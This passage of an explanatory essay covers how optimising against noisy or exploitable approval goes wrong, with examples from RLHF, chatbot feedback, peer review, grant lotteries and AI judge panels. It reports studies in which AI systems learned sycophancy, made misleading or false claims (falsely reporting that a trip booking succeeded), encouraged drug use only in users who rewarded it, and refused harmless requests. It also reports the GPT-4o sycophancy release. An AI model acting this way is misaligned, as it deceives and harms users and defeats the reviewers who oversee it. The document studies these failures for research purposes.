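They then reran the reading experiment with a general reward model and gave the passage to both the AI and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the AI reason before answering. As the AI's reward rose, its accuracy now rose too, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

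In a further run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, the pattern Chandna and colleagues define as reward hacking. The passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the other changes were enough to stop the decline. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance still fits Wen and colleagues' hypothesis, which requires only that training raise approval without improving correctness. Nobody showed the rerun's answers to human evaluators, so we do not know whether the answers had become more persuasive.

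The challenge is also limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. It has less effect on the programming result, which had the largest rise in approval. They found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems. It also limited the AI's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but they did not rerun this training. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly that incentive operates in standard training with paid annotators.

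Wen's group replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human review, and that the human judges in an earlier study did not see the whole passage either. This is a fair defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, because a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read and the human readers had three minutes. It is a weaker defence of withholding most of the passage from the AI, which could read all of it even when the reviewer is short of time.

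Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix does omit the passage from the reward model's listed inputs, but it also omits the passage from the AI's, so few readers would have noticed.

### What the approver can see

Both experiments suggest that an approver who cannot see the evidence will reward persuasiveness, while one who can see it may also reward truth. The idealised formula for RLHF illustrates the difference. Suppose half of an AI's answers are correct and, independently, half are persuasive. The approver gives one point for persuasiveness and, if it can check the evidence, two more for correctness. With λ at 1, training has this effect:

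| Share of answers | Before training | Approver cannot check | Approver can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Persuasive | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 25% | 37% | 9% |

Persuasiveness increases equally in both cases. Access to evidence makes wrong answers much rarer, but the remaining wrong answers are still more persuasive than before. An approval process should therefore give the approver the source material and enough time to use it, and should still measure how often they accept answers known to be wrong.

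Sometimes an approver has to decide before the evidence exists. A shopper who has just talked to a sales assistant cannot know whether the product will be any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of an AI shopping assistant, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. The simulated outcome did not depend on the assistant's claims, so the second version could not raise its rating by making a product sound better than it was.

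The researchers then had 200people shop with one of the two assistants. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
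| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could not distinguish the two assistants, although people using the first would have done better on average by buying nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of an AI's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the AI made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

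### Ratings from users and ratings from annotators

The people whose approval trains an AI may be paid annotators or the AI's users. Annotators usually follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's requests. Users judge answers about their own work, health or relationships, and only when they choose to. Some evaluators resemble both groups, such as Chatbot Arena's voters, who are users but compare two answers side by side, as annotators often do.

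*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why users are easier to exploit than annotators. An AI normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so a trick has to work on annotators in general. But it can learn a lot about a user from the conversation and tailor the trick to that person.

Suppose encouraging a bad habit pleases 2% of people by one point and displeases everyone else by half a point. An AI that cannot tell people apart loses 0.47 points on average by encouraging the habit, so training discourages this behaviour. An AI that recognises the 2% gains a point each time it encourages them, and can behave well with everyone else. Annotators who talk with the AI before rating it lose some of their protection against being singled out this way, because they also reveal things about themselves.

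Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users, played by language models. In conversations resembling therapy, 2% of the users gave good ratings to an AI that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The AI learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after training, because those tests did not include the kind of user it had learned to encourage. The experiment shows that an AI can learn to single out such users if they exist, but it does not measure how many real users are like this.

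In another test, the AI tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. The AI learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the AI stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so an annotator's later agreement with a recorded choice is poor evidence that the choice was accurate. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the training signal but hardly changed the usual measure of the models' accuracy. A developer who relied on that measure would have missed the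 problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the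 effect of the ratings. The update also changed memory and the data the model learned from, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. It did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

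User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. The trial could not reveal a taste for flattery that the new users shared with the earlier ones. Only the expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour by a different standard, gave a warning. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials go well.

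### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of user approval more directly. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot to earn predicted hearts as well as rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a different weight on hearts in each version. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

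| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

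The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so its fall suggests that users and annotators wanted different things. Some of the fall may have happened because training effort went into hearts instead of helpfulness. Neither group is automatically right, but there are reasons to distrust the hearts. The reward model that predicted them was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a harmful request. The 28% increase was also only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, so the reactions of a small minority changed the chatbot's tone for everyone.

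### Whether users prefer answers that harm them

Hearts and thumbs-up ratings are more worrying because people don't reliably mark down flattery when it matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. They randomly assigned each person an AI that either affirmed the user's actions or did not. People who talked to the affirming AI were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher for quality and trusted it more.

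An experiment with 804 people judging invented conflicts gave similar results. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in total. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. The experiments show that training on user ratings would reward sycophancy, but they do not establish that such ratings made these models sycophantic, because they compared finished models and did not train any.

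Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in real use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an automated system to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so the ratings may not represent all users.

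The problem extends beyond users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for distortion.

Asking for ratings later, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistant, would catch only some of these harms. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many of the senders soon regretted it. In about 50 other cases, people adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories, and often acted on them. Most still held the beliefs afterwards, so they would probably have given Claude a good rating later too.

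## Choosing how hard to select

Someone who cannot remove an approver's errors can still decide how much to rely on the approver's scores. The four main ways to rely on them less help with different errors.

| Option | Where it helps | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the scores | Noise, especially when some scores are noisier than others | Shared and exploitable errors |
| Limit the number of candidates | Rare exploitable errors, and noise that is greatest for bad candidates | Errors common enough to appear in a small pool |
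| Stop optimising earlier | Errors that grow as an AI moves away from its original behaviour | Errors that were common from the start |
| Choose at random among good candidates | Rare exploitable errors, and noise in close decisions | Errors that decide which candidates count as good |

### Correcting the scores

Shrinkage moves every score towards the average, and moves the noisiest scores furthest. Smith and Winkler recommend it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. In the normal model, a fraction h² of a candidate's lead over the average is quality, so the best estimate of its quality is

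average score + h² × (score − average score)

Suppose proposals score 5 out of 10 on average. Proposal A has one review, which gives it 8. Proposal B has three, which average 7. At the noise level estimated for NeurIPS, one review has a reliability of 0.29 and the average of three has 0.55. More of A's lead over the average proposal is therefore likely to be luck. Shrinkage lowers A's 8 to 5.9 and B's 7 to 6.1, so B is the better choice.

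If A's 8 also came from three reviews, shrinkage would lower it only to about 6.7, and A would stay ahead. When all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies every candidate's lead by the same number, so it cannot change their order. It still helps when a decision depends on the score itself. In the earlier example with 10,000 proposals, it lowers the top score from 8.9 to 7.1.

To apply shrinkage, the approver must know how much quality varies among the candidates. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is not obvious what to assume, and the assumption can decide the outcome. In the gold coin example, one box had an exact label of 50 and the best of the noisy labels was 60. If boxes contain 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of less than about 6, the label of 60 shrinks to below 50 and the exact box is the better choice. With a larger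 standard deviation, the noisy box is better.

An approver with many candidates can estimate the variance in their quality by subtracting the noise variance from the score variance. But *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that a wrong assumption may be especially harmful after selection, and proposes experiment-specific correction factors to make the results less sensitive to it.

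AI developers have tried a related correction. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a version of best-of-N that subtracts a penalty from an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. This works if the uncertainty measure is low for typical answers and high for the unusual ones that reward models tend to misjudge. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies a similar penalty during RLHF. The AI kept improving for more than 950 training steps, longer than with the other reward models tested. In one case, an AI trained with an ordinary reward model learned to refuse harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty still answered them.

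Shrinkage does not remove errors that reviewers share. If 0.15 of the measured reliability of 0.55 comes from shared error, the top proposal's corrected score is still 7.1, but its true quality averages only 6.5. Shrinkage also does not remove exploitable error, because an answer that fools the approver keeps its lead unless something marks its score as less reliable. Hu and Tang's calibrated acceptance rule, also a form of shrinkage, did not improve their self-improving systems over whole runs.

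### Limiting the number of candidates

A developer can protect against rare errors by generating fewer outputs. In the worked example, halving the pool from 10,000 outputs to 5,000 lowers the winner's average quality by only 0.1 standard deviations of the score. If one output in 10,000 fools the approver, halving the pool also reduces the chance that it contains such an output from 63% to 39%.

Conferences and funders limit submissions mainly because they are short of reviewers. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours. For 2027, ICLR allows at most 20 papers per author and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25. ICLR also lets authors who have never published at a major venue submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In September 2025, the NIH began limiting each lead researcher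 to six applications a year.

The conferences' caps affect very few people. By ICLR's count, fewer than 0.2% of its authors had submitted more than 20 papers in the previous round. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore simulated ICLR's rule for new authors and two stricter limits that no conference has adopted. In each simulation, the conference accepted the same number of papers as before.

| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted |
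|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 10% | 10% | 84% |
| Each lead author submits only their best two | 24% | 24% | 89% |

ICLR's rule did not improve selection because a past acceptance based on noisy reviews is weak evidence of an author's ability. After three simulated conferences, authors with a past acceptance were better than the others by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Authors in their first round made up 29% of the pool but led 76% of the papers the rule blocked.

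The limit of two papers saves much more time because authors drop the papers they think are weakest. But it also removes about 6% of the best papers before anyone reviews them. In the simulation, authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does. If real authors do not, the limit would lose more good papers.

### Stopping early and penalising distance

Early stopping means ending training before over-optimisation starts to lower quality. The developer cannot tell from the approval score when that happens, so they have to measure quality in another way.

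The distance penalty in RLHF also limits optimisation, but weakening it quickly magnifies scoring errors. In the idealised formula, halving the penalty by raising λ from 2 to 4 increases the advantage of an answer overrated by one point from 7.4-fold to 55-fold. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds that the effect of scoring errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

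The penalty limits only the average change in behaviour, which is why it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, as described earlier. Suppose training raises the average score by making outputs that score above some high threshold t more common. If the average starts near zero, giving them a frequency of 1/t raises it by roughly one point or more. Kwa and colleagues show that the distance this adds is approximately

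new frequency × log(new frequency / original frequency)

Raising the threshold lowers both the new frequency needed and the original frequency. Which of these matters more depends on the tail of the score distribution. The table compares normal scores with heavy-tailed scores that exceed t with probability 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Distance, normal scores | Distance, heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|
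| 5 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.08 |

When scores are normally distributed, getting the same gain from more extreme outputs requires more distance, so the penalty on distance discourages them. When scores are heavy-tailed, it requires less distance, so the way to raise the average with the least distance is to produce a very extreme output occasionally.

The reward model that Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text did not have this weakness. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have added a distance of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. They suggest that developers can prevent the severe form of the problem by capping the reward, although a cap may cause other unintended behaviour if some outputs are extremely valuable.

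Distance penalties also do little to limit errors that are common in the AI's original answers. If half of those answers are persuasive, raising the share to 73% adds only 0.11 to the distance.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more common each output can become, instead of limiting the average change. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It works as follows:

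- Start with a distribution of outputs or actions that people trust. This could be what humans typically do, or what an AI wrote before anyone trained it on approval.
- Rank the possible outputs by approval score.
- Draw one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies.

Each output in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. This holds for any kind of harm, including harms nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

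Suppose again that one output in 10,000 fools the approver. With q at 10%, the chance of choosing such an output is at most 0.1%, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000. But when nothing goes wrong, quality is lower. At a reliability of 0.55, the average true gain is about 0.97 standard deviations of the score, compared with 2.12 for best-of-10,000.

The right value of q depends on how harmful the fooling outputs are. The table gives the average true gain, including this harm, in standard deviations of the score, if fooling outputs always rank at the top.

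| Method | Fooling output 3 worse than average | 100 worse | 1,000 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random output (q = 100%) | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| q = 50% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| q = 10% | 0.96 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| q = 1% | 1.42 | 0.45 | −8.55 |
| Best-of-10,000 | −1.12 | −62 | −631 |

Best-of-N with a small N gives a similar guarantee, because it makes no output more than N times as likely as it was before selection. Best-of-10 therefore has the same maximum risk, 0.1%, as a quantilizer with q at 10%. Its true gain is 0.85, compared with 0.97 for the quantilizer, but it needs only ten outputs and no estimate of where the top 10% begins.

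The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If 5% of its outputs fool the approver and rank at the top, a quantilizer with q at 10% chooses one of those outputs half the time. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If the agent makes ten in a row with q at 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the guarantee offers little protection against harm that only the whole sequence causes.

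*When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing suits a task where an action may be much worse than it looks but not much better, and where the people who supplied the trusted examples seldom made the mistakes that the score misses. If hidden losses are small and hidden gains can be large, picking the top-scoring action is better. If both can be unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution gives any guarantee. The essay leaves it to experiments to show whether important real tasks suit quantilizing.

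### How funding lotteries work

Funders also choose at random among good candidates, but usually because reviewers cannot tell them apart. Under partial randomisation, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and a draw decides some or all of the awards. *With Grant Proposals Hard to Tell Apart, Countries Use Lotteries to Break the Deadlock* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Research on Research Institute has recorded more than ten funders that use or have tested this system, with 11 new cases since 2022. Grants range from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million. According to DORA, which promotes better research assessment, funders that have adopted lotteries include the Volkswagen Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome.

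The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only in close cases. Since 2022 it has used a statistical model that gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks. A proposal wins funding if its whole range lies above the funding line and is rejected if the whole range lies below it. If the range crosses the line, the panel may draw lots. Huxiu's *Why Are More and More Research Funds Drawing Lots to Decide Who Gets the Money?* (2026) notes that the panel can also decide to fund none of these proposals.

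Other funders rely more on chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among all acceptable proposals for its exploratory grants since 2013, and the British Academy has done so for its small research grants since 2022. A German foundation for university teaching holds the draw first, to decide who may submit a full application.

### What a lottery costs

If two proposals near the funding line differ by 0.2 standard deviations in score, and reliability is 0.55, the higher-scored one is better only 56% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss instead of by score lowers expected quality by about 0.06 standard deviations. Choosing at random among proposals with very different scores lowers it much more. The table applies the normal model to a funder that can support 20% of proposals.

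| Rule | Average true gain |
|---|---|
| Fund the top 20% by score | 0.77 |
| Fund the top 15%, and draw lots for half of the next 10% | 0.76 |
| Draw lots among the top 60% | 0.35 |
| Draw lots among all proposals | 0 |

Drawing lots near the line, as the Swiss do, therefore gives up almost none of the gain from selection. The British Academy's draw is closer to the third rule, because about 60% of applications pass its quality check and it funded 19% in its 2025–26 round. In the model, such a draw gives up 54% of the gain, however reliable the scores are. This loss matters less if the scores predict little. If scores have a correlation of only 0.19 with citations, as in the earlier estimate for NIH, the average result would be 0.12 standard deviations above average with the draw, instead of 0.26 without it.

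Scores can still be informative below the usual cut-off, as Wang found for papers that ICLR had rejected. But that comparison included every kind of rejected paper, while funders' lotteries normally exclude weak applications first.

### What the trials have found

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so most of the change in awards probably came from who applied. The Academy's head of research grants told *Nature* that many researchers had not applied because they expected those at leading universities to win.

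The trial had no comparison group and does not yet show whether the funded research is better or worse. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to collect results from grants that last up to two years.

Lotteries do not necessarily save much work. Funders who had tried them called the savings "negligible" in Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021). The British Academy still checks every application, and it now receives many more. The German foundation avoids most of that work by drawing lots before the review. Huxiu reports that the foundation's estimated reviewing costs fell by about 68%, while women's share of the awards rose from 38% to about 47%. But reviewers never see the full proposals of applicants who lose the draw, however good those proposals are.

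Critics of grant lotteries object that a draw ignores how well a project fits with existing methods and problems, which experts can judge. They also expect the public to dislike taxpayers' money being awarded by luck. In their favour, The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that luck has always played a part in choosing among applications above a certain level of quality. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants may find an open draw easier to accept.

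A lottery does not correct an error that reviewers share in the quality check before it. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a project on a little-studied language with one on English, where data and early results already exist. Reviewers can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if they always do, the other language remains little studied. If that preference makes the project on the little-studied language fail the check, it never enters the lottery.

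Lotteries reduce the reward for pleasing reviewers, because extra polish cannot help a proposal that would pass anyway. But applicants near the pass mark still have a reason to exaggerate. If AI tools let nearly everyone pass, the funder is drawing lots among nearly all proposals, and the gain from selection falls towards zero. Anyone who can easily generate passing proposals could also enter many times, so a lottery open to AI-written proposals needs a limit on entries per applicant.

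## Combining several reviewers

Choosing less aggressively does not make an approver more accurate. Adding reviewers can, because individual errors partly cancel in an average.

### What averaging removes

At the noise level estimated for NeurIPS, 2.45 times the variance of quality for one review, the average of k independent reviews has

reliability = k / (k + 2.45)

The table shows this for the best of 10,000 candidates in the normal model. Its last two columns are in standard deviations of true quality, because adding reviewers narrows the spread of the scores.

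| Reviews per candidate | Reliability | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.07 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.86 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 3.37 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 3.63 | 0.45 |

The first few reviewers improve the choice most. Going from one reviewer to three raises the true gain by about 0.8, while going from eight to twenty raises it by less than 0.3. The overstatement keeps shrinking quickly as the panel grows, so a large panel is most useful when a decision depends on the score itself.

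Extra reviews take a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with eight reviews per paper instead of three. Papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% were accepted 90% of the time instead of 74%, but reviewing took 16 hours per submission instead of 6. Raising that acceptance rate to about 95% would take around 15 reviews, or 30 hours, per submission.

### Why search concentrates on shared error

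Averaging does not reduce an error that every reviewer makes. Suppose a third of the variance that reviewers agree on is shared error, the proportion Arbuzov and colleagues assumed when they simulated reviewers swayed by polished presentation. The share of the score variance that comes from true quality is then

(2/3) × k / (k + 2.45)

This never exceeds 0.67, however many reviewers there are. In the normal model, the winner's lead over the average candidate divides in the same proportions as the variance:

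| Reviews per candidate | Quality | Shared error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

With three reviewers, most of the error in the winner's score is noise, but with 20, almost three-quarters of it is error the reviewers share. Going from three reviewers to 20 increases both the winner's lead in true quality and the absolute size of its shared error by 27%, because with less noise, selection acts more strongly on everything the reviewers agree on.

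The effect is starker when reviewers only accept or reject. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly accepts 1% of bad outputs. The table shows how many bad outputs get through, depending on how many of those mistakes all three share.

| Rule | No shared mistakes | A tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer accepts | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| A majority accepts | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
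| All three accept | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a tenth of the mistakes are shared, requiring unanimity lets through 1,000 times as many bad outputs as it would if the reviewers were independent. About 99.9% of those outputs exploit shared mistakes, so an AI that keeps trying until all three reviewers accept will rarely succeed by fooling each of them separately. Training against an average score also favors shared mistakes. An answer gains half a point if one of eight reviewers overrates it by four points, and four points if all eight do.

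### Averages and lone enthusiasts

Funders can combine scores in ways other than averaging. Some use golden tickets, which let one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. According to Wang, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the idea.

The case for golden tickets is that averaging favours proposals nobody dislikes. Wang cites studies in which evaluators gave lower scores to work far from their own, one negative review carried disproportionate weight in a group, and reviewers disagreed more about riskier proposals. If unusual projects are also more likely to be great successes, a lone enthusiast may have noticed merit that is lost in the average. But the enthusiast may just be the reviewer with the largest error. In the normal model with equally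 noisy reviewers, the average contains all the information about quality in the scores, and the gap between one reviewer's score and the others' is pure noise.

Wang tested this on the 10,625 rejected ICLR papers mentioned earlier, asking which ones each rule would have selected if the conference had accepted 10% more papers. Wang measured lone support as the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. The outcome measure was the paper's citation percentile after two years among submissions from the same year.

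| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by average score beat ranking by lone support by 7.75 percentile points. Ranking by lone support was equivalent to a lottery within a margin of five points, which Wang set after seeing preliminary results. In a separate comparison of 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, a rating above the acceptance threshold from one reviewer made no clear difference to citations.

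These rules only imitate golden tickets. A real ticket holder can use only one ticket, may know things that the scores do not express, and would probably use the ticket on a favourite. The rule based on the highest single score may therefore imitate golden tickets more closely than the rule based on lone support, and it did almost as well as the average.

Citations are also a poor test of whether golden tickets serve their purpose. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and two years is a short time for unconventional work to gain recognition. An average percentile is also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, because a paper that transforms its field can rank only slightly above one that is merely popular. The results are good evidence against lone support as a general sign of quality, but they don't show whether it helps to find exceptional work.

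Golden tickets carry an additional risk when candidates are optimised for approval, because a candidate has to fool only the most gullible reviewer (the first row of the table of acceptance rules).

Average scores can also do better than an expert who overrides them. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, chairs chose a paper from the top 0.5% as a spotlight or oral 37% of the time. Choosing by the reviewers' average scores raised this to 66%. Keeping the chairs but increasing the number of reviews from three to eight raised it only to 43%. The simulation treats the chairs' departures from the scores as noise, although some reflect which talks would interest an audience.

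### What discussion does

Reviewers who discuss a candidate can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also converge without learning anything. In the re-created NIH panels, discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. Wang cites another study in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Discussion also barely changed the correlation between the mean scores of the two 2021 NeurIPS committees, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after.

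At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards. Reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. Those whose ratings were well below the others' were the most likely to change them.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this convergence to isolate its effect, using papers whose quality they knew. They defined quality as whatever the judgments of a paper's reviewers share. They gave each simulated review the final rating of a real review that had started with the same rating and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' ratings. The changes therefore followed the real pattern but added no information about the papers.

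| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reviews before the replay | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between reviews after the replay | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Accepted papers that ranked in the top 32% by quality, before | 62.8% | 61.3% |
| Accepted papers that ranked in the top 32% by quality, after | 59.6% | 57.7% |

Reviewers agreed more, but selection got worse. About a third of the papers that the changes added to the accepted list belonged there, compared with half of those they removed. The replay leaves out the benefits of real replies, which can correct a reviewer's mistake or improve the paper. But it does show that discussion improves the list only if such corrections outweigh this harm, and that greater agreement is not evidence that they do.

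*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested discussion on scientific questions with known answers. People read two AIs' opposing arguments, chose an answer, and then discussed it in small groups. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after.

When a panel of AI judges made up of three copies of one model had to agree, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Discussion helped more varied panels of seven judges drawn from five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

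A panel can keep the benefit of independent errors by recording every score before discussion starts. The organiser can then see whether a later change corrects a specific mistake or only moves a reviewer closer to the others.

### Panels of AI judges and reward models

Developers can add AI judges much more cheaply than people, so they often combine several. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), explains what this achieves by dividing each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part that is the judge's own. If the parts are independent and there are J judges, then

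error variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / J

average disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, which depends only on the judges' individual errors. If four judges have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.075 and the error variance of their average is 1.025. If another four have no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, they disagree ten times as much, but the error variance of their average is only 0.25.

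Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the error the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Comparing the panel with one stronger judge is not enough either, because that judge's own noise looks like an error the whole panel shares. Two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other avoid this problem.

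If any two judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of J judges reduces error as much as this many independent ones:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for judges that chose the better of two answers.

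| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strongest models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8. However, the reference answers were human majority votes, so a mistake that most people share counted as correct.

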